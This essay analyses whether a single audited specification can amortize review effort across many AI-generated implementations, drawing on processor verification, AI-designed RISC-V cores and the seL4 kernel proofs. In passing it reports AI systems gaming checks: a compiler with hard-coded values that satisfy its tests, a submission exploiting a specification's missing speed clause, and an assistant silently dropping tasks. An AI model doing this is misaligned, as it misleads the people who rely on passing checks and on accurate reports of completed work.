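# Amortizing one large specification across many AI-generated implementations

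## The argument that one specification can pay for many implementations

A software specification describes what a program must do, and an implementation is a particular body of code that can be checked against it. A specification may be a formal one written in mathematical logic, an executable one (a simple program whose output defines the correct answer), a prose document, or a set of tests.

Interest in specifications has grown because AI systems now produce code faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. If people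 could audit a specification and have a machine check the code against it, they could skip most of that reading. But a specification complete enough to replace the reading may be as long as the code, which would leave the reviewer with just as much to read.

One answer is to amortize the work of writing and auditing the specification. People do that work once, and AI systems then rewrite the code, optimize it and port it to other languages or platforms as often as anyone wants. The initial work is spread over all the implementations that someone checks against the specification. How well this works depends on how much work each check takes, how many implementations there are, and how often people change their minds about what the program should do.

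### Checking code against a specification

The strongest check is a refinement proof, a machine-checked proof that the specification allows everything the implementation does. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result covers every possible input, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, relies heavily on this point in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He wants a trusted kernel of a few thousand lines to recheck every proof, so that nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. The difficulty has been the amount of work these proofs take. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) reports about half a person-day of proof work per line of code for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, though he thinks AI systems could take over that work within a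 few years.

Differential testing takes much less work. The tester runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares the results, or runs one implementation beside a reference model, a simple program written for clarity that serves as the specification of a faster one. Once the comparison harness exists, testing each further implementation takes mostly machine time. However, the harness compares only the behavior that the test inputs trigger. Hillel Wayne's *Let's Prove Leftpad* gives the contrived example of an addition function that subtracts when its arguments are exactly 12976 and 14867, and adds correctly otherwise. Random pairs of 16-bit integers would need about 500 million trials for a 10% chance of hitting the bug, whereas an attempt to prove the function correct would fail every time.

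A conformance suite is a set of tests, independent of any one implementation, that every implementation must pass. Anyone can run it on new code without the old code, which makes it convenient for ports. Its weakness is that the tests are fixed. De Moura gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks. It contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite and will not generalize. He concedes that randomized tests would probably have caught this, but holds that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed way of testing.

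### The size floor

The size floor is the claim that the complexity of a program's intended behavior sets a minimum length for a complete specification, which may therefore be as long as the code. The software essayist Joel Spolsky treated this as nearly a tautology, because a specification that settled everything about a program's behavior would contain all the information needed to generate the program. *Is this software world's equivalent of the perpetual motion machine* (2008), a blog post that quotes him, takes him to mean that the formal statement of what must be true when a program finishes is so complex that it essentially is the program. The post's author was unconvinced and read the argument as a claim that logic cannot apply to programs at all. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez has since raised a version of this objection to documents written for AI agents, arguing that a detailed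 specification is code.

Wayne's leftpad is a good place to see the floor. The function takes a padding character *c*, a width *n* and a string *s*, and puts copies of *c* in front of *s* until the result is *n* characters long. If *s* is already that long, it comes back unchanged. In a Python-like notation, with *v* for the output:

```
code             v = c * max(n - len(s), 0) + s

specification    len(v) = max(n, len(s))
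                 everything in v before the copy of s is c
                 v ends with s
```

Wayne chose the function partly as a joke, and he thinks it works well as an exercise because its specification is longer than its code. In his Lean version, the body fits on one line and the specification takes three theorems. The Dafny version (Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover) has three postconditions for a loop of about five statements, plus four lines of intermediate facts that the prover needs. Somebody could shorten the specification to "the output is the right number of *c*'s followed by *s*", but that would only restate the program in English.

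Larger programs usually leave more room for a specification to be shorter than the code, because the code contains many details that a description of behavior can omit. Adam Chlipala, who works on formal verification at MIT, argues in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that the gap between specification and code often corresponds to the sophistication of a program's performance optimizations. For example, a specification can require a sorted list without including the code that sorts it quickly.

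In the limited measurements available from circuit design, specifications grew much more slowly than code. The system in *VeriLadder* (2026) rewrites a prose description of a circuit until a builder model can use it to produce a circuit that a tool verifies as equivalent to the original. The 16 designs above 100 lines had a median of 110 lines of code and 20 sentences of specification. Small designs had more sentences than lines, because the prose also has to give the interface, the reset and the timing. Sixteen designs of about 110 lines are a small sample, and sentences and lines are different units. Some descriptions also partly described the implementation, since 41% of the refined descriptions for designs with internal signals mentioned at least one of those signals.

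Specifications can also be short because they leave things out. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* distinguishes full verification from partial verification, which covers only a subset of the specification, and many short specifications are short because they are partial. The implementer decides whatever they omit. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified software, gives an example. When agents were free to write their own code along with the proofs, one submission satisfied optimality requirements that no agent had met with the supplied code. Because the specification had no clause about speed, the submission could use an exponential-time algorithm that was close to a transcription of the specification and useless in production.

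### Keep the specification, replace the code

Chlipala gives the most ambitious version of the reply to the size floor. In *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* he predicts that code as programmers know it will become a throw-away by-product, as assembly language already is for most of them, and that the long-lived artifact will be the highest-level description of requirements from which tools can reliably do the rest. An organization would regenerate all its code in response to a new kind of attack or a better algorithm, much as it now recompiles a program when a library changes.

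Chlipala uses a thought experiment to show how good the specification would have to be. A government splits every software project between two contractors who are bitter rivals. One writes the specification, and the other may write any program that meets it, so the specification writer must always assume the least charitable reading. If the specification holds up, the government can give it, or slightly changed versions of it, to a succession of adversarial implementers. Chlipala thinks this could in theory be an entirely safe way to maintain a program. Programmers have used the same idea on a smaller scale for years. *The Adversarial Implementation* (2017) recommends imagining a hostile but conforming implementation when deciding whether a language standard permits a piece of code.

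The follow-up essay compares this with SQL, the database query language. A query describes which rows to return, and the database engine works out a plan for fetching them. Teams keep the queries in version control and discard the plans. The plan can change from day to day, as long as the answer is correct and arrives soon enough. Chlipala would like most programming to work this way, but with performance requirements in the specification, which SQL mostly lacks, and a machine-checked proof for each generated program. He rejects English as the specification language because a code generator can misinterpret it, innocently or maliciously, and because having people check each interpretation creates a bottleneck.

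De Moura reaches a similar conclusion by considering the finished component. He describes a verified open-source library as a public good whose proofs anyone can audit and whose implementation anyone can replace while preserving the guarantees. To make the specification easier to write, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct. A person and an AI system write this simple model together, then the AI system writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. De Moura and Chlipala disagree about what should generate the code. De Moura is content to have language models write code and proofs as long as a kernel checks them, while Chlipala thinks of such models as souped-up search engines and expects logic-based tools to do better, at lower cost and latency. The amortization argument requires only a cheap generator and a sound check.

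The separation of specification from implementation is older than language models. Eduardo Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, points to GeneXus, a commercial platform on which developers maintained a formal model of a business application and a generator turned it into COBOL, Java, C# or RPG. The developers did not need to read the generated code, because the generator was deterministic and covered a fixed kind of application. A language model has neither property.

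Di Santi tested whether a stochastic generator can do the same job. He froze two specifications, one for an order-pricing engine and one for a program that grants or refuses access requests, and had one model (GPT-5.6 Luna) implement each of them ten times in LLVM's intermediate code, a low-level language that compilers use. No run had access to another's output. He ran each pricing program on nine hand-checked and boundary cases, four orders from unknown tax jurisdictions and 1,000 random orders. He ran each access program on 1,020 cases, and a harness compared the results with those of an independently written reference program. All twenty programs passed every case.

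That is real reuse of a specification, though nobody used the programs afterwards. Both tasks are tiny (the pricing specification is about 70 lines), and neither program keeps any data between runs. Zero failures in ten attempts is also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of about one in four. Di Santi admits that the bound is loose. He worries more about programs that do keep data, because a regenerated version can lose undocumented decisions that the existing records depend on. Chlipala answers that the next version's specification must include the ability to start from the old database. That seems right, but it makes the specification longer by adding the old data format.

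*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Martin Monperrus, 2026) reports an even smaller experiment. Claude Code wrote a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then implemented the same specification again. Monperrus checked both implementations by hand against the specification, which he says one engineer can audit in under five minutes. He concludes that reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of each implementation. At 926 words, the specification is far below the size floor for a coding agent, and Monperrus's rule is to treat whatever it leaves undescribed as intentionally undefined.

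### The arithmetic in reviewer hours

Numbers are needed to tell when the argument works. The natural unit is an hour of a competent reviewer's time, because human attention is the scarce input. Rewrites that preserve behavior, such as optimizations and ports, should be treated separately from behavior changes, because only behavior changes require someone to edit the specification as well as the code.

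| Symbol | What it counts | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | full implementations over the program's life, including the original | varies |
| R | hours to review one implementation by reading it | 50 |
| v | hours to check one implementation against the specification | 5 |
| S | hours to write and audit the specification | 50 |
| M | behavior changes | varies |
| k | live versions: implementations in use and maintained at the same time | varies |
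| D | hours to review one behavior change in one version's code | 2.5 |
| E | hours to review that change in the specification | 2.5 |
| w | hours to re-check one version after the change | 0.5 |

Without a specification, reviewers read every implementation once and every behavior change once per live version, for a total of NR + MkD hours. With one, they pay S at the start, v for each implementation, and for each behavior change E once plus w per live version, which comes to S + Nv + M(E + kw). Subtracting the second total from the first gives the saving:

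$$\text{Saving} = N(R - v) - S + M(kD - E - kw)$$

The values in the table are illustrative, not measured. They assume that the code and the specification are each 10,000 lines long and that reviewers read 200 lines an hour, which guides to code inspection often recommend as a maximum. Reviewing either document therefore takes 50 hours. A behavior change touches 500 lines in each, which takes 2.5 hours per document to review. Making the specification as long as the code assumes the size floor holds in full, so these figures are the hard case for amortization.

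If the owners of one program keep it and change it (N = 1, k = 1), the specification adds 5 hours of work at the outset and another half hour for each behavior change. Reviewers read the change in the specification instead of in the code, but the re-check takes extra time. The objection is correct in this case, because a specification as long as the program is extra work when nobody rewrites the program.

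If the owners rewrite the whole program once and retire the old version (N = 2, k = 1), they save 2 × 45 − 50 = 40 hours. They still lose half an hour with each behavior change, so 80 changes cancel the saving. If they instead maintain five ports at once (N = 5, k = 5), they save 175 hours at the start and another 7.5 with each behavior change, because the reviewer reads the change once instead of five times.

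A rewrite raises only N, while a port also raises k. The saving on implementations outweighs the specification once N exceeds S/(R − v), which is 1.11 with these numbers, so two implementations are enough. Behavior changes add to the saving only when k exceeds E/(D − w), here 1.25, so at least two versions must be live. A program with one live version and many feature requests keeps losing some of its saving between rewrites, however little work the rewrites take. The argument therefore depends largely on how often real programs change what they must do, which people who study software history have measured.

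Other inputs affect the result more than N does. If the specification can be 1,000 lines, with correspondingly smaller changes (S = 5, E = 0.25), a single program that is never rewritten saves 40 hours, plus 1.75 hours per change, without any amortization. The amortization argument matters only to the extent that a minimum size really keeps specifications from being that short.

S is the input most likely to be too low. Fifty hours covers reading a finished specification but not writing it, as if an AI system had drafted it correctly without human labor. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that does formal methods for clients, illustrates the labor involved. When a Galois consultant asks whether the specification should allow some behavior, the client has never thought about that situation, or about the next one, and wants to know how long this will take. If S is 250 hours,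 one rewrite loses 160 hours. Five live ports start with a 25-hour loss and recover it on the fourth behavior change. With only one live version, the owners would need six full implementations to save any time, not counting behavior changes.

The estimate of v is also fragile. At the seL4 rate of half a person-day per line, proving 10,000 lines would take 5,000 person-days, or 40,000 hours, compared with 50 for a review. R − v is then about −40,000 hours, and each further implementation adds to the loss. Until AI systems began writing proofs, the amortization argument could therefore hardly work for refinement proofs, at least when counted in hours, though it could work for tests.

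### What the arithmetic takes for granted

R and D count as savings only if somebody would otherwise have spent those hours, and there is a fair amount of evidence that nobody would. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still for automated accounts. If R and D are zero for the five ports, the specification saves nothing and adds 75 hours of work, plus 5 for every behavior change.

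For those 75 hours, the owners get the assurance of five programs that somebody has checked, instead of five that nobody has read. Kleppmann frames the choice this way too, and would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handcrafted code with bugs. Whether the assurance is worthwhile depends on what the bugs would have cost, which he observes has been less than the cost of a proof for most systems. Assurance is easy to confuse with saved review hours, because the same specification produces both. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, is clearly an example of assurance. Its author never read the generated code line by line. One invariant about the conservation of money, with its proof, carried over unchanged from one-time to scheduled payments while the code grew substantially. This reuse saved no planned review hours, and it covered only that invariant, not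 the bank's whole behavior. The author judged the rest from specification reviews, runtime checks and simulation output.

The arithmetic also assumes that passing verification is evidence that an implementation is correct. A pass from a proof checker shows only that the code meets the specification, and the value of passing tests depends on the tests. It is harder to say what a language model's approval shows. Di Santi warns against letting a model grade code that it or a similar model wrote, since it is likely to approve its own flawed logic. A reader of *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* on LessWrong argued to Chlipala in favor of model-based verifiers, saying that they make more errors but can handle far more kinds of requirement. Chlipala accepted that tradeoff for software that is not security-critical. He added that a proof assistant can in principle handle any correct program, since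 the proof is easy to check even though it is hard to write.

There is also little reason to expect v to be the same for every implementation. In *Vero*, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications about a supplied implementation of Huffman coding, a compression method, but none when it also had to write the code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests language models on writing code together with proofs, found that specification length was the weakest of the three predictors of failure it examined, while longer solutions failed more often. This is mildly encouraging about the size floor, since a long specification does not by itself seem to make the model fail, but it is discouraging about checking a 10,000-line program in five hours of human time. Long specifications caused a different problem in the banking study, where the AI system sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole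 sections once the document was longer than a few pages.

The remaining premise is that the specification correctly states what people wanted, which no proof can establish. As *claimcheck* (2026) points out, a verifier compares code with a specification, not with the requirement behind it. In its Dafny examples, every specification that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it examined reference problems that researchers had prepared with care. Human reviewers and a proof attempt together confirmed errors in 22 of 300 problems. Fourteen of these were errors in the specification, and for nine of the fourteen somebody had already proved that a runnable check agreed with the written statement, even though the statement itself was wrong. This problem is unavoidable because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains,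 the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

Wayne's collection of leftpad proofs contains 22 implementations in 20 systems that share an informal specification, but the formal statements that the provers checked are not the same. In *Breaking provably correct Leftpad*, Luke Plant ran four of the implementations on the same awkward inputs. When asked to pad "résumé" to ten characters, with each accent stored as a separate code point, the Java, Haskell and Lean versions added two dashes and the Rust version added none. Plant wanted four. He acknowledges that he gave the Rust code raw bytes, and that the other obvious way would have matched Haskell and Lean. None of the proofs was faulty. The three shared clauses of the specification mention the length of a string, which each language defines in its own way, and each proof used its own language's definition. In his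 reply to Plant, Wayne calls this a case of proved properties that do not match what people need.

Amortization makes such errors more damaging. Monperrus notes that a mistake in the specification propagates to every generation of the implementation and to every language. People who review five implementations separately get five chances to notice a mistake, but with one specification they get only one, at the audit. Implementations that are easy to generate can also help test the specification. Monperrus suggests giving it to two engineers or two independent models and looking for differences in visible behavior, each of which marks an ambiguity. *AfterVibe* (2026) automates a similar test. A fresh model with no access to the original code rebuilds the program from the specification, and where the result fails a condition, another model strengthens the text. Both methods find gaps and ambiguities,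 but they will miss a clause that is clear and wrong, because every implementer will follow it.

Users also rely on behavior that no one specified. Hyrum's law holds that, given enough users, somebody will depend on every incidental feature of a program. A rewrite can remove such a feature and still pass every check against the specification, so the owners will count it as behavior-preserving. When readers raised this problem, Chlipala first responded that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help avoid them. When the users are programs, he thinks a tool could check each new release against their code. For human users, he calls the problem an open research question.

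## Processor instruction sets: one specification, many chips

Processors are the clearest existing example of one specification with many implementations. An instruction set specifies which instructions a processor has, which bit pattern represents each one, and what each one does to memory and to the registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots. Any chip that implements the instruction set correctly runs the same programs, whatever its circuit design.

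The British company Arm designs an instruction set and processors that implement it, and it licenses the instruction set to other companies that design their own. Slides by Alastair Reid, who worked on Arm's formal specifications, give a figure of 16 billion processors a year (Reid (2017), *Creating Formal Specifications of Real World Artifacts*). N in the saving formula is far smaller because it counts designs, and engineers check each design against the specification only once, however many copies factories make.

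### What the specification contains

Arm's v8-A instruction set, for phones and larger computers, has 1,280 instruction encodings, which take up more than 2,500 pages of the manual. Its v8-M instruction set, for microcontrollers, has 384 encodings, which take up more than 600 pages. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) attributes the length partly to corner cases, such as some encodings forbidding particular registers and many instructions taking effect only under a condition. According to Arm's *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017), the machine-readable specification also covers memory protection, exceptions and privilege checks.

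The manual contains almost nothing about speed. Fast processors overlap instructions, run them out of order and predict which way a branch will go, but none of this should change the results of a single running program. A three-stage microcontroller and a much more elaborate design can therefore implement the same manual. Chlipala attributes this gap between specification and code to performance optimization. The gap narrows when several processor cores share memory, because programs can then observe some of the reordering. Peter Sewell and Jean Pichon-Pharabod, who work on formal specifications of such systems, report that the past lack of a precise account of this behavior caused widespread misunderstanding.

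Reid's team spent five years on tools that turn Arm's official manuals into executable specifications. The manuals already described instructions in pseudocode, which became a full language, ASL. Because the specifications could run, the team could test them with the conformance suite Arm normally uses on processors, and they ran billions of instructions through them before using them to verify anything else.

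Sail is another language for describing instruction sets. Researchers derived a Sail model of Armv8-A automatically from Arm's internal specification. It has about 23,000 lines and is complete enough to boot Linux. The Sail model of RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement, also boots Linux and has only a few thousand lines. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, adopted the model as its official formal specification.

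### From one instruction to a check on a pipeline

Reid and colleagues named their method ISA-Formal, and addition is a good instruction to explain it with. In Arm's 16-bit encoding, seven fixed bits identify the addition and three groups of three bits name the registers. The rule for it is short:

```
if the instruction now completing is ADD Rd, Rn, Rm
then after.R[d] = before.R[n] + before.R[m]
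```

A pipelined processor is difficult to design because it has several instructions in progress at once. It fetches one while it decodes another and calculates the result of a third. An addition may need a number that an earlier instruction has calculated but not yet written to its register. Forwarding circuits pass the number directly to the addition, and control logic must select the current value each time.

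Engineers therefore write an abstraction function, which reads the pipeline's internal signals and computes what the registers would hold if instructions ran one at a time. Applying it just before and just after an instruction completes gives the `before` and `after` in the rule. The processor discards an instruction's bit pattern soon after decoding it, so the engineers also write a pipeline follower, which carries the pattern from stage to stage and stalls whenever the real pipeline stalls. They then attach the rule to the design as an assertion. A model checker starts from an empty pipeline, considers every sequence of instructions up to a fixed length, and reports any that break the assertion.

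For a full instruction set, a tool generates the rules by translating the manual's ASL into Verilog, the hardware description language that the model checker takes as input. The tool also splits the verification into thousands of small checks that run in parallel.

In one unreleased Arm processor that could start two instructions at once, an instruction sometimes read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition had failed. Triggering the bug took at least five instructions, aligned in a particular way. The model checker found it in two minutes with about a dozen rules. In another processor, the decoder wrongly allowed an instruction to fuse with its neighbor into a single operation. Arm had tests to confirm that fusion happened when it should, but testing is poorly suited to showing that it never happens otherwise.

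Reid and colleagues applied ISA-Formal to eight Arm processors and found bugs in all of them. The first three were trials with hand-written rules, so only the other five count as reuse of the specification. Those five ranged from small microcontrollers to a 64-bit out-of-order design and follow different Arm manuals, so no single specification served all of them. Reid and colleagues report the defects only as percentages. A quarter affected floating-point and vector instructions and 21% affected memory instructions, although the method does not check the arithmetic inside the floating-point unit or the memory system itself.

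The checks also found errors in the specification. Reid calls this a virtuous circle in *Verifying against the official ARM specification* (2016), because every processor that engineers check also tests the text that the next one will use, but he again gives no count of the errors. Finding them partly answers the worry that one wrong clause will spread to every implementation. Arm's designers had not generated these processors from the formal text, so a disagreement could mean that either the processor or the specification was wrong.

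ISA-Formal does not fully verify a processor. It covers instruction sequences only up to a fixed length, and the team checked only some processors for lost, duplicated or reordered instructions in the pipeline. Exceptions, instruction fetching and memory management also need further checks.

### What each new processor still needs

The abstraction function and the pipeline follower depend on the internal design, so every new processor needs its own. For the five processors, this code was 2,400, 2,250, 4,600, 1,000 and 2,500 lines long. The longest was for the most complex design, and the shortest was for one that still lacked a follower for floating-point registers. Writing the code requires working closely with the processor's designers. Reid and colleagues consider about 2,500 lines a modest amount of code. It is roughly a ninth of the length of the Sail model of Armv8-A, though lines in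 different languages are only loosely comparable. Out-of-order processors were easier to handle than in-order ones in one respect, because they have a single place where instructions take effect in program order.

The RISC-V community has reduced this effort with a standard trace format, the RISC-V Formal Interface, through which a core reports each instruction as it completes. According to YosysHQ's *Verification procedure*, the documentation of the riscv-formal tool, most cores then need only a wrapper module and a configuration file to get bounded checks. Somebody still has to connect the core's signals to the interface. The testing system TestRIG uses an extended version of the format to inject instructions into a core. RISC-V International's *Featured Work* (2025) lists the Sail model, two simulators and hardware from the 32-bit Ibex core to the 64-bit out-of-order Toooba among the implementations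 TestRIG works with. Researchers have checked five processors in this way.

Other groups use the same specifications for purposes the architects did not need to plan for. ARM Research slides from 2016 show Arm's specification supporting test generation, fuzzing, information-flow analysis and software verification. At the hardware company lowRISC, Ploix (2026) is extending ISA-Formal to a RISC-V core with CHERI memory protection, and wants complete proofs instead of bounded ones. The Ethereum Foundation describes the Sail RISC-V model, translated into Lean, as the ultimate source of truth in the verification of SP1. SP1 is a program rather than a chip, and it produces cryptographic proofs that RISC-V code ran correctly.

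Smaller projects can benefit too. *rvsail*, on Docs.rs, claims to have verified 222 of 223 circuits and operations against the Sail model and to have found two faults in other people's projects. One was an unconnected wire in an encryption circuit, which had gone unnoticed for 12 years. Nobody appears to have reviewed these results independently.

A shared specification is also more likely to save money on chips than on ordinary software, because chip companies already pay for checking, while software owners might not read the code at all. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a single fabrication run can cost tens of millions of dollars and that verification often accounts for more than half of a chip's development cost.

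### New versions and old chips

Architects mostly change an instruction set by adding to it. RISC-V has a small base and optional extensions, and a processor's description lists the extensions it implements. For example, RV32IM means the 32-bit base integer instructions plus multiplication and division. A chip that implements RV32IM stays correct after architects add vector instructions, because the instructions it implements have not changed. RISC-V manuals are versioned by date, such as version 20191213 of the main volume, while Arm uses version numbers.

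Changing the behavior of an instruction set takes much less work than changing software with several live versions. Nobody can update the circuits of a chip that customers already own, so a revision adds little work for old designs. The architects edit the specification once, and later designs adopt the change or leave it out. Almost all the work saved by sharing the specification therefore comes from new designs.

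New processor designs probably outnumber numbered revisions of the specification, but for a single company the margin may be small. Published figures do not allow a precise comparison. Reid and colleagues say that Arm regularly adds changes, without giving a rate. Arm published the v8-A manual in 2013 and had reached version 8.3 by 2017, which is three numbered revisions in about four years. Meanwhile, Reid's team was checking five processors in development, and a processor takes two years or more to develop. That suggests two designs a year or slightly more from this group alone, not counting designs by Arm's licensees.

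Custom instructions are an exception, because no existing model covers them and a company that adds one to a RISC-V core has to specify it. *LACE* (2026), a system in which language models add instructions to RISC-V processors, avoids comparing the new core with a reference simulator because the language model would have to extend the simulator too, and might make errors there. LACE uses riscv-formal instead, which still requires somebody to state correctly what the new instruction does.

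### Processors written by AI agents

AI agents have begun to write RISC-V processors, so processor design is one of the few areas where people have tried amortization in the form its supporters describe.

Krishna and colleagues at the chip-design company Verkor gave their agent system a 219-word requirements document. Twelve hours later it had produced the layout of a working core, in several variants, with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz. The document could be so short because it named the RISC-V instructions to support, and the agent had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a simulator of the instruction set. It mainly settles what the manuals leave open, such as the memory interfaces and the clock rate. It also limits the average number of cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the system sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. *Vero* had the same problem when its specification lacked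 a clause about speed.

The agent checked each core by running the same test programs on it and on Spike, then comparing the register writes and memory operations. One comparison exposed an instruction that should have been discarded after a jump but ran anyway and overwrote a register. The agent traced the mistake to the logic that clears the pipeline. The final core matched Spike on all the test programs, including the CoreMark benchmark. Krishna and colleagues report no formal verification.

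The auto-arch-tournament project used stricter checks on a simpler task. According to AI Beat (2026), agents proposed 73 changes to an existing five-stage RISC-V core. Each change had to pass formal verification, simulation alongside a reference model, and a speed measurement on a programmable chip design. In just under ten hours, the project kept ten changes, which raised the core's speed from 301 to 577 CoreMark iterations per second. All ten were rewrites that preserved the core's behavior, and the agents did not need to change the specification. The article does not report how many of the 63 rejected proposals were incorrect and how many were merely slow. The project's author considers the agent loop easy to build and the verifier hard.

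In Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, agents under human supervision turned a single-cycle core into one that runs instructions out of order, up to three at a time. The tests compared the program counter and register write of every completed instruction with those from a Python model of RV32IM. The final core also had to produce matching output in a full simulation and in two runs on a physical board. The Python model was written for the project, so its value as a specification depends on how carefully someone checked it against the official one.

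The largest design came from Berkeley. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), agents improved BOOM, an open-source out-of-order core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. The final run took less than a month, and the new core ran a standard benchmark suite 2.34 times as fast as the old one when synthesized in an old 130-nanometer process. In a modern 16-nanometer process, its longest signal path was about 14% worse than the original's. To check correctness, the system ran short RISC-V unit tests on each candidate, and the researchers then ran the full benchmark suite, some 30 trillion instructions, on the final core. But benchmark programs repeat the same loops many times, so they are a weak way to find a fault that requires an unusual sequence of five instructions.

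Testing against a simulator also misses any error that the simulator shares with the core. *SimFuzz* (2026) reports that its fuzzing tool found 17 bugs in RISC-V processors and their reference simulators, 14 of them new. Some appeared in both XiangShan, an open-source processor, and NEMU, the simulator that its developers test it against. One of these involved an encryption instruction that an older core, Rocket, had also implemented wrongly, so the developers of the two cores had evidently found the same part of the manual difficult. AI agents that read the same manual may well repeat such errors, so a simulator that a language model wrote alongside the core would be a poor check.

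### Who pays for a shared specification

Arm has a clear reason to pay for its formal specification, because it owns the instruction set and can use the specification in every processor it designs. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) argues that the industry depends on many specifications without such an owner, including those for processor architectures, programming languages and network protocols. Its example is C, where no vendor controls the specification or would be the only one to gain from improving it. University funding is also poorly suited, since a specification needs maintenance for as long as people use it, and each successful one so far has taken a substantial research group many years.

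For example, using the illustrative figures from the previous section, a specification takes 250 hours to write and audit, and saves 45 hours on each implementation. A company with two implementations would save only 90 hours, so it has no reason to write one. Ten such companies would save 900 hours in total, but only if one of them wrote it anyway or they agreed to share the work. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod want governments, companies and philanthropists to jointly fund the shared work, which they estimate would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

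RISC-V suggests that a shared specification can sometimes be written without a single owner. The credits for its Sail model cover 2014 to 2024 and include university researchers, employees of Google and Microsoft, and smaller chip companies such as Codasip and Bluespec. The work took a decade, though, and the model is much shorter than Arm's.

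## The seL4 kernel: one specification across four processor architectures

An operating-system kernel has to change when it moves to a different processor architecture, because it controls memory, interrupts and access rights, which each architecture handles differently. seL4 is a small kernel that researchers in Sydney wrote together with a refinement proof, which they completed for 32-bit Arm in July 2009. They and Proofcraft, a company that a former head of the group co-founded, have since extended the proof to x86-64, RISC-V and 64-bit Arm.

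The opening section's calculation assumed that every implementation needs proof work at seL4's original rate, which made each port far more work than it was worth. The seL4 ports give some idea of how much of the original proof work people have to repeat.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the work that ordinary programs cannot safely do for themselves. It runs threads, passes messages, keeps programs' memory apart and checks capabilities, which are tokens that each give a program the right to use a particular object. Device drivers and file systems run outside the kernel.

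The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, using sets, lists and functions. The executable specification defines how the kernel does it. It starts as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translates that prototype into the proof assistant Isabelle. The third is the C code. The table gives their sizes in 2009, with effort figures from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014).

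| Description | Lines as written | Lines in Isabelle | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | about 2 person-years, plus 3 person-months for the translation |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 2 person-months |

The abstract specification is a little over half as long as the C code, or a third as long if both are counted in Isabelle. The executable specification is 87% as long as the C code when both are counted in Isabelle, so it is close to the size floor. The proof covers only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C because it leaves out the code that starts the kernel, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by the Sydney group Trustworthy Systems.

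The abstract specification is shorter mainly because it leaves choices open. Its scheduler may pick any runnable thread or the idle thread. In the executable specification, the kernel searches its queues from the highest priority down and takes the first runnable thread, which requires additional rules for keeping those queues consistent.

That freedom later caused a problem when the team wanted to prove confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn information it has no right to. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any thread, an implementation could pick according to a secret and still satisfy the specification. The team therefore had to make the abstract specification deterministic and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months, compared with four to write the original specification. Notes in the seL4 proof repository now describe the abstract specification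 as a family of specifications, with points that a proof can leave open or fill in.

### How the refinement proof works

The proof that the C code refines the abstract specification has two stages. The first shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the second shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Each stage uses forward simulation. The team defines a relation between the states of the two descriptions, then shows that for every step the more detailed one can take from related states, the less detailed one has a matching step that leaves the states related again.

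Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every call. For example, if one kernel object refers to another, it must be possible to trace back from the second to the first. The team proved more than 150 invariants. The stage from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, 80% of which went into invariants. The stage down to C took less than 3 person-years.

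In the terms of the earlier formula, writing the specification (S) took very little effort and checking the code (v) took a great deal. But the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs in the algorithms or the design. Anyone who had audited the abstract specification before the proof began would have had to audit much of it again.

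The specification has also saved effort even with a single implementation. Because the C code refines the abstract specification, the team could prove security properties about the specification and transfer them to the code. Proving integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without the right to do so, took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, including the repairs, compared with an estimated 20 person-years or more for a direct proof.

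### What the ports cost

The first proof, for 32-bit Arm, took about 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues attribute 11 of them to proof work specific to seL4 and the other 9 to tools, libraries and proof automation. The evidence about the later ports is rougher. Gernot Heiser (2020), of the Sydney group, explained on the project's mailing list why he expected 64-bit Arm to be easier than 32-bit Arm, but gave no figures.

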